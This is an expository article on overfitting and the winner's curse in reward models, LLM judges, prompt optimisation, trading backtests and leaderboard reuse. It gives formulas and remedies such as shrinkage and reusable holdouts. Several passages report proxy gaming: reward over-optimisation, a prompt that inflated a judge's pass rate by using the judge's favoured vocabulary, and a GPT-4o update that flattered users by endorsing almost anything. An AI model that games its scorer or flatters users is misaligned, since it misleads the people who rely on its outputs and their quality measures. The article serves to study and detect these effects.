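# Overfitting and selection bias in learned reward models and tuned decision rules

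## What it means for a selected rule to look better than it is

A decision rule is any fixed procedure that turns observed features into a choice, a score or a forecast. A spam filter is a decision rule, and so is an instruction to buy a share when its price crosses some level. People usually fit such rules to past cases, or try several and keep whichever did best. The chosen rule usually scores higher on those cases than on new ones, partly because of luck that doesn't carry over to a fresh sample. A rule can also look better than it is because the score measures something other than what its users want, in which case it may look just as good on a fresh sample.

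### A reward model, a judge and a trading rule

A reward model scores the outputs of another model, and developers train it on human or machine judgements. Its main use is in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one of the methods that turn a raw language model into a usable chatbot. A person reads two replies to the same prompt and marks the better one. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives the usual way of learning from such pairs. The reward model assigns each reply a number r, and the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference:

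P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean even odds, and if A leads by 2, people prefer it about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward model to maximize the probability this formula gives to the preferences people marked. The developer then trains the chatbot, called the policy in this setting, to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

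An evaluation rule can do a similar job without training. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tuned one for medical notes written by AI scribes. A language model acting as judge reads the consultation transcript and the note and flags mistakes. In the first of three attempts, an automatic optimiser rewrote the judge's instructions over 40 rounds, using a pool of 79 judgements from 22 consultations, and ended with 21 candidate prompts. The researchers wanted a prompt that caught many omissions while flagging at most 10% of faultless notes. The selected prompt flagged 2 of the 22 faultless notes in the pool, or about 9%. On consultations outside the pool, it flagged faultless notes in 49 of 224 judgements, about 22%, and flagged notes with real omissions hardly more often, at 23%. In other evaluation rules, the tuned part is a single number, such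 as the score below which a note counts as faulty.

Suppose a trader uses a spreadsheet to compare rules for holding a share index. Under each rule, the trader holds the index whenever its average price over the last few days exceeds its average over some longer period, and holds cash otherwise. Ten choices for the short period and ten for the long one give 100 rules. A backtest simulates how each rule would have performed on historical data and yields its Sharpe ratio, which is the mean return, usually in excess of a risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of the returns. The trader keeps the rule with the highest ratio. Because markets have only one history, a trader who has used all of it to choose a rule has to wait for new data to test that rule.

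### Training, selection and held-out data

Training data determine the adjustable parts of a rule, such as a reward model's weights. The selection set, which machine-learning papers often call the validation set, is used to score the candidates and choose which one to keep. Held-out cases are not used for fitting or choosing. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends using 10–20% of the labelled cases to experiment freely with prompts, 40–60% to compare a fixed list of candidates, and 20–30% for the final estimate.

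A test set is no longer held out once someone uses its results to make a decision. Lecture notes from Georgia Tech give the example of two equally good hypotheses whose errors are measured independently. If each measured error is as likely to fall below the true error as above it, the lower of the two falls below the true error 75% of the time. Using that comparison to choose a hypothesis turns the test set into a validation set and makes its error estimate for the chosen hypothesis optimistic.

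Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measure the error as overstatement, which is the gain on the selection set minus the gain on held-out cases. Comparing gains removes any luck the starting rule had on the same sample. In a later, more careful attempt, Fox and colleagues found a prompt that gained 5.2 points on the 20 consultations used for selection and lost 2.3 points on 47 held-out ones, an overstatement of 7.5 points. Neither change differed clearly from zero, so the 7.5 is a rough figure.

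### Five sources of false success

A rule's selection score can overstate how good the rule is in at least five ways. Testing the rule on new cases of the same kind, scored in the same way, would reveal some of these errors but not others.

A reward model can fit noise during training because every sample contains accidental patterns. If the longer reply happened to win in most of 200 preference pairs about cooking, a flexible reward model may credit length in a way that people in general would not. Its accuracy then drops on new pairs from the same population, where the accident doesn't recur. According to Lambert, developers usually train on the pairs for a single pass to limit the problem.

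*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* points out that when someone compares alternatives on one labelled sample and reports the winner's score from that sample, the score is biased upward, even if the underlying model never changes. This bias is called the winner's curse, and it can easily arise with the medical judge. A prompt that truly flags 22% of faultless notes will flag two or fewer out of 22 about one time in nine, so a search through 21 prompts has a fair chance of finding one that looks safe only by chance. Small samples can also hide real differences. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompt versions each got 16 of 24 development cases right and then differed by 8.34 points on 120 held-out cases. A fresh sample reliably exposes this kind of luck if it is large enough.

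Adaptive reuse means consulting the same data repeatedly, with each new candidate shaped by earlier results. An engineer or an optimiser builds on the edits that raised the score, and over many rounds the rule collects features that suit those particular cases. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) reports a run in which an optimiser accepted one of 20 edits. The edit raised F1, a measure of how well answers overlap with the correct ones, from 0.620 to 0.776 on the selection set, but held-out F1 fell by 3.22 points. Because the optimiser accepted only one edit, the cause could also be plain selection luck, which is hard to distinguish from adaptive reuse by looking at the results. On a mathematics task in the same study the gains did carry over, so reuse doesn't always do damage. Testing on new cases can reveal the damage where it exists, but only if the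 results don't guide further edits, because a test set that a team consults every week soon becomes another selection set.

Leakage occurs when information from the test cases or the test period reaches the rule before the test. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (2026) describes an experiment that deliberately caused leakage by copying 0, 2, 4 or 8 validation examples into a model's prompt. Prompts that reused more of the examples had inflated validation accuracy and poor accuracy on held-out cases. The held-out cases revealed the problem because the leak did not extend to them, but leaks often extend to fresh data too. Fox and colleagues kept all the notes from one consultation on the same side of the split because such notes share a transcript and a list of facts, so a "new" note about an old consultation would repeat the leak. A backtest that relies on company accounts as later corrected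 has the same defect in every year of the database, so only live trading, with the figures available on the day, would reveal it.

Of the reasons a selected rule can look better than it is, a proxy that measures the wrong thing is the one that fresh data of the same sort can't expose. A proxy score is the measured score that someone optimises in place of the quality they want. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a prompt change raised the share of outputs passing a judge's check of their reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary the judge favoured, and the system identified defects no more precisely than before. This is one self-reported incident, but the mechanism is easy to follow. Finding the fault took a different kind of measurement, because the same judge would probably have favoured that vocabulary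 just as much in new documents.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, found that three prompt optimisers raised the share of exactly correct answers on a question-answering benchmark by 21 to 34 points, but violations of a citation requirement that the score ignored rose by a net 10.7 to 41.6 points. Most of this increase came from a cap on response length. The optimised prompts made the model reason first, and it often reached the cap before it produced an answer in the required form. Testing the prompts on new questions with the same score would have confirmed the improvement in correct answers without revealing the additional violations.

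Errors in a proxy cause harm when they favour some candidates over others. If a score is too high by the same amount for every output, as Wahi notes, the ranking and the choice are still right.

### Twenty rules that are right half the time

An analyst tests 20 rules for predicting whether a price will rise or fall the next day, scoring them all on the same 50 days. Each rule has a true accuracy of exactly 50%, and their errors are independent. The standard error of each rule's measured accuracy is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. A single rule named in advance has about a one in ten chance of scoring at least 60%, but the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is about 88%.

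Suppose 20 independent rules are each right half the time, and each is tested on 50 days. Their scores will have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of about 0.071. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, a figure that depends only on the number of draws, so the best rule will score about 0.50 + 1.87 × 0.071 ≈ 0.63. On the next 50 days it will on average be right half the time, and the 13 percentage points of apparent skill will disappear.

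With 500 days, the standard error falls to about 2.2 points and the best rule scores about 54%. Ten times as much data cuts the excess by a factor of about three (the square root of ten).

A small sample also makes it easier to select the wrong rule. Suppose one rule is truly right 60% of the time and 19 others are useless. Over 50 days, the good rule scores 60% on average, but the best score among the others is about 63%, so the good rule usually isn't selected. Over 500 days, the best score among the others is about 54%, so the good rule is nearly always selected.

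Real candidates are seldom independent. Variants of one prompt, or of one moving average, tend to make mistakes on the same cases, so luck raises the best score less than it would among 20 unrelated rules. Even so, the selected rule's score can be inflated by as much as in the example. When Hu and Tang let language models rewrite their own instructions and kept each version that scored better, the final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection cases, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

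### Two samples or two goals

Lambert distinguishes overfitting from over-optimisation. In overfitting, accuracy improves on the training data but gets worse on held-out data for the same task. In over-optimisation, the policy's improvement on the proxy is real, but the proxy diverges from what people want. His examples include long, confident replies that score well without being more helpful.

In a well-known case, OpenAI shipped an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025, and the chatbot began to endorse almost anything users told it. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics. OpenAI rolled the update back on 28 April.

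A line of algebra separates the two gaps. Let S be a rule's average proxy score on the selection set, P its average proxy score over all cases of that kind, and Q the quality people want, expressed on the same scale. Then

S − Q = (S − P) + (P − Q).

The first bracket is the gap between samples, and it tends to shrink as the selection set grows. The second is the gap between goals, and more data of the same kind does not change it. A held-out test that uses the same scorer estimates only the first bracket.

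Overfitting and over-optimisation are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. One of Lambert's examples of over-optimisation comes from Bai and colleagues, who in 2022 split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one and checked it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. But the two reward models had the same goal and differed in which pairs they had seen, so on Lambert's definition much of this looks like overfitting. And if the annotators in both halves liked confident prose, both reward models would reward it, and the check would not detect that bias.

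Over-optimisation can also result from too little data. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) shows that the standard estimate of the reward converges on the true one as preference data accumulate, but a policy optimised against an estimate from limited data can be far from the best available. Usage of the terms "overfitting" and "over-optimisation" also varies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) treats overfitting as the supervised-learning form of over-optimisation.

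When true performance rises and then falls during optimisation, the cause may be a flawed scorer or a small selection sample, and the shape of the curve does not show which. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes over-optimisation as optimising against a reward model so far that the true objective suffers. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) describes much the same rise and fall for ordinary classifiers, where the only cause is a small selection sample. Telling the two apart requires changing one thing at a time, first testing on new cases with the old scorer and then rescoring the same cases with a better one.

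### What each kind of evidence can show

Probability theory can prove that a selection bias exists and give its size under stated assumptions, such as independent candidates and a previously unused sample. Theory alone can't establish whether the prompts or trading rules that people actually compare meet those assumptions.

Controlled experiments provide a reference for checking how good a selected rule really is. Cawley and Talbot generated artificial cases from four overlapping clusters, so they knew the best achievable error rate (12.38%) and could generate unlimited test cases. Hu and Tang used real tasks with 600 held-out questions each, which still left a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points on every measured effect. Experiments on reward models often use another model's scores as the true reward, so they can't detect errors that both models share. All of these results may not hold for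 tasks and models outside the experiments.

Records of how selected rules perform in actual use are messier, because a drop in performance can have several causes. If a trading rule returned 10% a year in its backtest and 3% afterwards, the difference may be due to luck in selection, but the market may also have changed, or rivals may have copied the rule.

Audits of published studies count how often researchers kept a held-out set or reported how many candidates they tried. These counts show how often studies left room for error. A study that lacks one of these safeguards may still be right, and an audit of methods alone can't measure how inflated any particular result is.

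## How large the bias is when the best of many scores is chosen

The 20 forecasting rules that were right half the time differed only by chance, so all of the winner's apparent skill was luck. In practice, candidates usually differ in quality too, and part of the winner's lead is then real. The size of that part depends on how many candidates there are, how much their true quality differs, and how noisy their scores are.

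### Why unbiased scores give a biased winner

In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that the winner's curse arises even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. They called this effect the optimizer's curse.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. Let candidate i have true value μ_i and measured score V_i. Call the candidate with the highest score k and the candidate that is truly best m. Then V_k ≥ V_m, because k won, and μ_k ≤ μ_m, because m is the best. Subtracting gives

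V_k − μ_k ≥ V_m − μ_m.

The right-hand side is the error in one particular candidate's score, which averages zero because the scores are unbiased. The left-hand side is the error in the winner's score, so its average is at least zero, and is exactly zero only if the best candidate is certain to win.

If a candidate is named in advance, the errors in its score cancel out over repeated samples. But the winner can be a different candidate in each sample, and a candidate is more likely to win when its error is positive.

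In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three alternatives have the same true value and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. This bias shrinks as the true values move apart. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives a bias of 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, up from the 0.22 reported in their 2006 paper, and 0.21 when they are two standard deviations apart.

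With a spacing of one, the alternative with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, so the score can be far off even when the choice is usually right. Gelman (2026), in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*, likewise says that the problem is an over-optimistic estimate of the decision's outcome, and that the decision itself may be sensible.

### A formula for the overstatement

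Hu and Tang use a normal model to split the winner's lead into a real part and a lucky part. In its simplest form, the true values of K candidates have standard deviation s, and each measured score equals the true value plus independent noise with standard deviation e. The measured scores therefore have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), which is larger than s.

The share of this variance that comes from real differences is the reliability:

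h² = s² / (s² + e²).

The best of K measured scores is on average κ standard deviations above the mean, where κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution. κ is about 1.03 for K = 4 and 1.77 for K = 16. A common approximation, √(2 ln K), is accurate only for large K and gives 1.67 for K = 4.

In this model, a candidate whose score is one point above the average is truly better than average by h² points, on average. The winner's lead over the average candidate therefore splits as follows:

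- measured lead = √(s² + e²) · κ
- real lead = h² · √(s² + e²) · κ
- overstatement = (1 − h²) · √(s² + e²) · κ

Animal and plant breeders use the same relation to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring.

Suppose a team compares 16 prompts whose true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. It tests each prompt on 100 cases. At an accuracy of around 80%, the noise in each score has a standard deviation of about 4 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 points, and the winner leads the average prompt by about 7.9 points. The reliability is 4/20, or 0.2, so the winner's expected true lead is only about 1.6 points.

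With 400 cases per prompt, the noise falls to 2 points and the reliability rises to 0.5. The winner now leads by 5.0 points, which is less than in the smaller test, but 2.5 of those points are real, so the chosen prompt is better.

| Candidates | True spread (s) | Noise (e) | Measured lead | Real lead | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 4 | 7.9 | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| 16 | 2 | 2 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
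| 4 | 2 | 4 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 4 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 7.0 |

Trying more candidates raises the winner's real lead as well as the overstatement, so a wide search can be worth doing even when its winning score is badly inflated. Testing 16 prompts on 100 cases each takes as many scorings as testing 4 prompts on 400 cases each. The real leads are nearly equal, 1.6 points in the wide search and 1.5 in the narrow one, but the winning score is too high by 6.3 points in the wide search and by 1.5 in the narrow one.

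In the last row, the prompts hardly differ in quality. The winner still leads by 7.1 points, almost as much as in the first row, and almost all of that lead is luck. A big lead is therefore weak evidence that the candidates differ in quality. Teams that make small changes to an already good prompt are likely to have candidates this similar.

### Correlated candidates and heavy tails

Candidates tested on the same cases share some of their noise. If the sample contains many easy questions, every score goes up and the ranking stays the same. Only the noise that differs between candidates can change which one scores highest, so it replaces e in the formula. In Hu and Tang's experiments, the part that differs made up roughly 44 to 60% of the noise variance in the measured gains.

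If half the noise variance in the 16-prompt example is common to all the prompts, the measured lead falls from 7.9 to 6.1 points, the real lead rises from 1.6 to 2.0, and the overstatement drops from 6.3 to 4.1. The shared noise still matters when the team compares the winner with the rule it started from. If the old rule did unusually badly on these cases, every new prompt will seem to improve on it. This error averages zero across fresh selection sets, but it can be several points in any one test.

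Correlation between the true values has the opposite effect. Variants of one prompt often have similar true quality, which makes s smaller, so luck accounts for a larger share of the lead. If we know only that candidates are correlated, we can't tell whether the bias is larger or smaller than it would be for unrelated ones.

The formula also assumes that true values are normally distributed. Suppose 15 of the 16 prompts are equally good and the last is 8 points worse. The standard deviation of their true values is about 1.9, and with noise of 4 points the formula predicts that the winner's real lead over the average prompt is about 1.5 points. But the average prompt is only half a point worse than the best, so no winner can have a real lead above 0.5. The bad prompt raises s but has little chance of scoring highest. Hu and Tang found occasional disastrous rewrites of this kind, and the normal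 model overstated reliability where they occurred.

If most changes do nothing and a few help enormously, the formula overstates the bias in very high scores, because those scores are more likely to reflect real improvements than the formula implies.

### Shrinking scores toward the mean

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust the estimates with Bayesian methods before choosing, which they call "disciplined skepticism". In the normal model, the adjusted score is

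average + h² × (measured score − average).

Shrinkage, which pulls every score toward the average, reduces the winner's lead from 7.9 points to 1.6. The adjusted score is the candidate's expected true value given all the measured scores. Selection uses only those same scores, so it adds no information, and the adjusted score needs no further correction for selection bias.

Shrinkage doesn't change the ranking when every score is equally noisy, but *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that it can also improve the choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 2 points around zero. One candidate scores 8 with noise of 6 points, so its reliability is 0.1 and its adjusted score is 0.8. Another scores 4 with noise of 2 points, so its reliability is 0.5 and its adjusted score is 2.0, which makes it the better choice.

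Shrinkage also helps in deciding whether to accept a change at all. If a change truly lowers accuracy by 4 points and the measurement noise is 4 points, it shows a positive gain about 16% of the time. Under Hu and Tang's model, the measured gain in those cases is too high by 6.1 points on average. So a rule that keeps any change with a positive score produces a winner's curse even with a single candidate. If proposed changes lower accuracy by 2 points on average, with a spread of 2 in their true effects and independent noise of 4, a change needs a measured gain of more than 8 points before it is more likely than not to be an improvement.

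The guarantee holds only if the assumed average and spread match those of the process that produces the candidates. Someone who assumes a spread of 4 points when it is really 2 will shrink the lead of 7.9 to about 4.0, which still overstates the true lead by 2.4.

Smith and Winkler used hierarchical models, which estimate the average and spread from the candidates themselves. Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu did so independently in a 2007 paper. The simplest version of this method subtracts the noise variance from the variance of the measured scores. In the 16-prompt example, this gives 20 − 16 = 4 on average, the correct value of s². But a variance estimated from 16 scores has a standard error of more than a third of its size, here about 7, so a single experiment could easily give zero or 11. Hu and Tang found that shrinkage brought winners' average leads to within 0.6 points of their held-out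 leads, down from a gap of 5.0, although the reliability estimated from any one run was imprecise.

Using a held-out set avoids the need to know the spread. The errors on that set are independent of the choice, so the winner's held-out score is unbiased as long as the scoring is unbiased for every candidate. However, holding out cases leaves fewer for choosing the winner.

### How long a backtest needs to be

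Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, applied the expected maximum to trading rules. They considered the worst case, in which every rule has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, so s = 0 and the winner's score is entirely luck. If returns are independent and normally distributed, the annualised Sharpe ratio measured over y years has a standard deviation of about 1/√y. Only measuring over more years reduces this noise, so using daily returns instead of monthly ones doesn't help.

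The best of N independent rules therefore has an expected Sharpe ratio of κ/√y. Ten useless rules tested on one year of data give a winner with a ratio of about 1.57. Solving for the number of years gives what the paper calls the minimum backtest length:

y ≈ (κ / target)² < 2 ln N / target².

Here the target is a limit on the Sharpe ratio expected from the best of a set of useless rules. With a target of 1, a trader can try about 7 rules on two years of data and about 45 on five years. To compare 100 moving-average rules, the trader would need about 6.4 years of data, if the rules were independent.

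Under the assumptions Bailey and colleagues make, someone who tries 45 useless rules on five years of data has about a 44% chance of finding at least one with a ratio of 1. It takes about 235 rules to raise the chance to 95%, so they overstate the risk when they write that anyone who tries more than 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find one. Still, a ratio of 1 in a backtest of the minimum length doesn't prove skill, because the best of the useless rules would reach it by luck nearly half the time. They call the minimum length necessary but not sufficient.

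Real trials are seldom independent, so Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the effective number of trials, which is the number of independent trials that the correlated ones are equivalent to. Statistical tests for a selected strategy use this number to calculate the score that luck alone would produce.

In their random-walk example, they generated 1,000 daily prices, about four years' worth, with no pattern to find. They then searched 8,800 monthly trading rules that differed in the day of entry, the holding period, the loss that triggered an exit, and whether the rule bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule entered on the 11th business day of the month, held for four days and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A test that ignored the search gave a probability of less than 1% that the rule's true Sharpe ratio was below zero.

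By their formula, 8,800 independent rules would have produced a best ratio of about 1.9 over four years, while about 100 would give a best ratio of 1.27 on average. This comparison is rough because it uses a single simulated price series, but it is consistent with the overlap between rules, since a rule that enters on day 11 holds mostly the same positions as one that enters on day 12.

A selected rule can also go on to perform worse than chance. When Bailey and colleagues simulated performance that tended to drift back toward its long-run level, rules with higher Sharpe ratios in the first half had lower ones in the second, and the selected rules lost money. Their claim that a good backtest can predict bad results depends on this kind of reversal. In their simulations without it, the selected rule's later performance was around zero.

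### When the fitted model also supplies the score

Many decision rules make a separate choice for each person or group, such as which discount to offer a customer, and each choice has its own winner's curse. If two options are equally good and their estimates have independent noise of size e, the higher estimate is too high by about 0.56e on average. Averaging over hundreds of groups doesn't remove this bias, because it has the same sign in every group. Rogard, Lu and Gelman studied a problem of this form.

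Such rules are also hard to check on held-out data. If a hospital gave a patient drug A, its records don't show what would have happened with drug B. So analysts often fit a model to past data, choose the option with the best predicted outcome for each person, and report the predicted outcomes as the value of the rule. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, call this model-based evaluation. They found it in 53 of the 55 papers with data-driven decision rules that they identified in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024. In 35 of the 53, the analysts used the same fitted model to choose the decisions and to score them.

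In sample splitting, an analyst fits one model to choose options and another, on separate data, to score them. This removes the selection bias if the second model's errors are random noise. The bias in the reported value is the second model's average error on the options that the rule selects. If both models make the same systematic mistake, the rule favors options that both overrate, and the bias remains.

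Bastani and colleagues give two constructions. In the first, a treatment's dose ranges from 0 to 1. The benefit rises in a straight line from 0 to a peak of 1 at a dose of 0.99, then drops to 0 at a dose of 1. An analyst with unlimited data on randomly assigned doses fits a straight line through zero. The line has a slope of 0.995 and fits almost perfectly, with a mean squared error of about 0.003, because only 1% of doses lie beyond the peak. It predicts the highest benefit, 0.995, at a dose of 1, where the true benefit is 0. A second unlimited sample would give the same line, so splitting the data would confirm the false result.

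The model in the first construction has the wrong functional form, but the second construction uses a model that can fit the truth. Refugees can go to location A or location B, and each has a characteristic x, normally distributed around zero. The true outcome in both places is b·x plus noise, for some positive b, so no assignment can improve the average. In the past data, random assignment sent nearly everyone to B.

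The model has one coefficient for x and another for an extra effect of x at B. Because almost all the data come from B, they determine the sum of the two coefficients, b, but provide very little information about how to divide it. The analyst uses ridge regression, which penalises large squared coefficients to keep estimates stable. For a sum of b, the penalty is smallest when the coefficients are equal, so ridge regression sets each to about b/2. The model then correctly predicts b·x at B but wrongly predicts b·x/2 at A.

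For people with negative x, A now looks better, because half of a negative number is closer to zero. The rule sends them to A, and the model predicts an average gain of b/(2√(2π)), or about 0.2b, when the true gain is zero. Overall accuracy stays high because the errors affect a location that is rare in the data. A model fitted to a new sample divides b almost the same way and predicts nearly the same gain.

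The proof shows that accuracy, stability, calibration, random assignment, a model family that includes the truth, and sample splitting do not together guarantee an honest estimate. It does not show that the bias is usually large. The construction makes location A rarer as the sample grows, but if the share of people at A were fixed and the model were correctly specified, the bias would eventually disappear. The result doesn't apply to choosing one treatment for everyone from a short list, because the average outcome under each randomly assigned treatment is already unbiased.

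Bastani and colleagues simulated a realistic case, the assignment of refugees to 43 American locations. They gave each person and each location its own effect on employment, with no interaction between them, so no assignment that filled the available places could raise the expected employment rate. They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and assigned 1,000 new ones. Model-based evaluation still gave estimated gains of around 60%. The bias was largest for gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, and smaller for the other two kinds of model, although that order changed in other versions of the simulation.

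An alternative is inverse probability weighting, which uses only real outcomes. It keeps the people whose past assignment matches the new rule's choice and weights each by one divided by the probability of that assignment. If those probabilities are known and the evaluation data was not used to choose the rule, the estimate is unbiased. It is also noisy, because with 43 equally likely locations, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would have gone where the new rule would send them. An augmented version corrects a model's predictions with real outcomes, which can reduce the noise without bringing back the bias.

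Published studies of refugee matching had used model-based evaluation to report employment gains of 22 to 75%. The simulation shows that this method could report gains that large even if matching had no effect, but not that this happened in those studies. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026) re-estimated the American gains in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, using inverse probability weighting and several augmented versions of it. The estimates stayed similar in size and were statistically significant in most cases. Bansak and several of the others had developed the original matching method, so this isn't an independent check, but it suggests that matching does help, even though the original evaluation was flawed.

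## What happens when the same test data are consulted repeatedly

The formulas so far apply when a team writes all its candidates before testing any of them. Under adaptive reuse, where earlier scores shape later candidates, the error in a score can be much larger. Adaptive data analysis is the study of this problem.

### Why the usual guarantee fails

Suppose a team fixes k candidates in advance and tests each on the same n cases. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that one candidate's measured accuracy misses its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The probability that at least one of the k misses by that much is at most k times as large. Setting 2k·e^(−2nε²) equal to 5% gives

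ε = √(ln(40k) / (2n)).

With 5,000 cases, ε is 1.9 percentage points for a single candidate, 2.8 for 50 and 3.3 for 1,000. The error grows only as √(log k / n), where k is the number of candidates and n the number of cases, so one large test set can be used to evaluate many candidates.

Hoeffding's inequality requires a candidate that doesn't depend on which cases ended up in the sample. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe an adaptively chosen candidate as a function of the earlier candidates and their scores, which depend on the sample, so the candidate does too. For the calculation to hold, k, the number of candidates, would have to include every candidate the team would have tried if the sample had come out differently. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that this number can grow exponentially. If an engineer chooses between two edits after each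 result, 50 tests can lead to 2^49 different final candidates, or about 560 trillion, although the engineer tests only 50.

### The leaderboard attack

In many machine-learning competitions, the organiser keeps the test labels secret and shows entrants their scores on a public leaderboard. Blum and Hardt describe how an entrant could climb it without learning anything about the task. Suppose the hidden labels are coin flips, so that no method can truly be right more than half the time. The entrant then does the following:

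1. Submit k labellings, choosing every label by a coin flip.
2. Keep the labellings that score at least 50%.
3. For each case, take the label that most of the kept labellings chose.
4. Submit the result.

With 4,000 cases, the score of a random labelling has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. Roughly half the labellings score above 50%, by 0.63 points on average. If the entrant keeps only these, each kept labelling agrees with any given hidden label about 50.63% of the time, and a majority vote amplifies this advantage. With 500 of 1,000 labellings kept, the expected number of correct votes on a case is 253, with a standard deviation of 11, so the majority is right about 61% of the time on the test cases but only half the time on new ones.

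| Random labellings submitted | Best single labelling | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| 1,000 | 52.6% | 61.1% |
| 4,000 | 52.9% | 71.4% |

Ordinary selection luck gives the best single labelling an excess of order √(log k / n). The majority vote's excess is about 0.23·√(k/n) when k is small compared with n, and Hardt (2017) proves in *Climbing a shaky ladder* that this excess is of order √(k/n) for any k up to n. Only the last submission depends on earlier scores, so a single adaptive step is enough to produce the larger excess.

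Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, rounded scores to five decimal places and limited how often entrants could submit. Rounding that fine doesn't stop the attack, which still works on 4,000 cases when scores are accurate only to about 1.6 points. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 labels, of which the leaderboard used 4,000. The attack strongly inflated the leaderboard score, while accuracy on the other 8,000 labels stayed near 50%.

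An organiser who publishes exact scores therefore needs the number of test cases to grow in proportion to the number of queries, k, to keep the error fixed. Drawing a fresh sample for every query would require about as many cases.

### A held-out set that can be reused

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to limit how much the answers reveal about any one case. They borrow a definition from research on confidential databases. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets S and S′ that differ in a single case, and any set of outcomes O,

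P(M(S) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · P(M(S′) ∈ O) + δ.

When ε and δ are small, replacing one case hardly changes the probability of any result. The same rule would have been almost as likely to result if a fresh case had replaced one of the test cases, so it should do about as well on fresh cases as on those in the sample. Unlike older definitions of stability, privacy also holds for a sequence of private steps, with somewhat larger ε and δ, even if each step depends on the results of the last.

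The simplest application is to add independent noise to every reported score. The number of cases needed for k queries then grows roughly as √k instead of k. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast algorithm can use n cases to answer many more than n² arbitrary adaptive queries.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, get further by answering less. Their reusable holdout, an algorithm called Thresholdout, stands between the analyst and the held-out cases:

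1. The analyst develops a rule on the training data in any way and submits it.
2. The algorithm compares the rule's average score on the training cases with its average on the held-out cases, adding noise to the comparison.
3. If the two are close, it confirms that they are close and gives no other information.
4. If they are not, it returns a noisy estimate of the rule's true score.

When the held-out data only confirm the training score, they reveal very little about the held-out cases, because the analyst already knows that score. The number of queries can grow exponentially with n, as long as the number of rules that overfit the training data grows no faster than n². In a test on synthetic data, a simple classifier overfitted an ordinary held-out set but not the reusable one.

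### Publishing only clear improvements

A leaderboard only has to track the best score so far, which is easier than scoring every submission. Blum and Hardt's Ladder algorithm uses a step size η. If a submission beats the published best score by more than η, the algorithm publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old best.

This gives the majority attack little information, because each new record makes the next one less likely. Only about log k of the k random labellings set a record. In the simulation with 4,000 cases, the final score stayed within the range expected for the best of k random labellings.

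The general guarantee comes from counting. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the published score can improve at most about 1/η times, and an entrant learns only when the improvements happened and how large they were. This limits the number of possible histories and gives an error of order

η + √(log(kn) / (ηn)).

A smaller η makes the published score finer but allows more possible histories. The two terms balance when η is of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), and the total error is then of the same order. For 1,000 submissions and 4,000 cases, this is about 0.16, or 16 points, before any constants, so the proven guarantee is much weaker than the result in the simulation.

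The step size η is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it to s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the case-by-case differences between the new submission and the current best. This amounts to a significance test at roughly the 15% level. They call the test heuristic because adaptive choices and repeated testing both violate its assumptions. On 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest about photo quality, it produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own method, but little overfitting had occurred in that contest.

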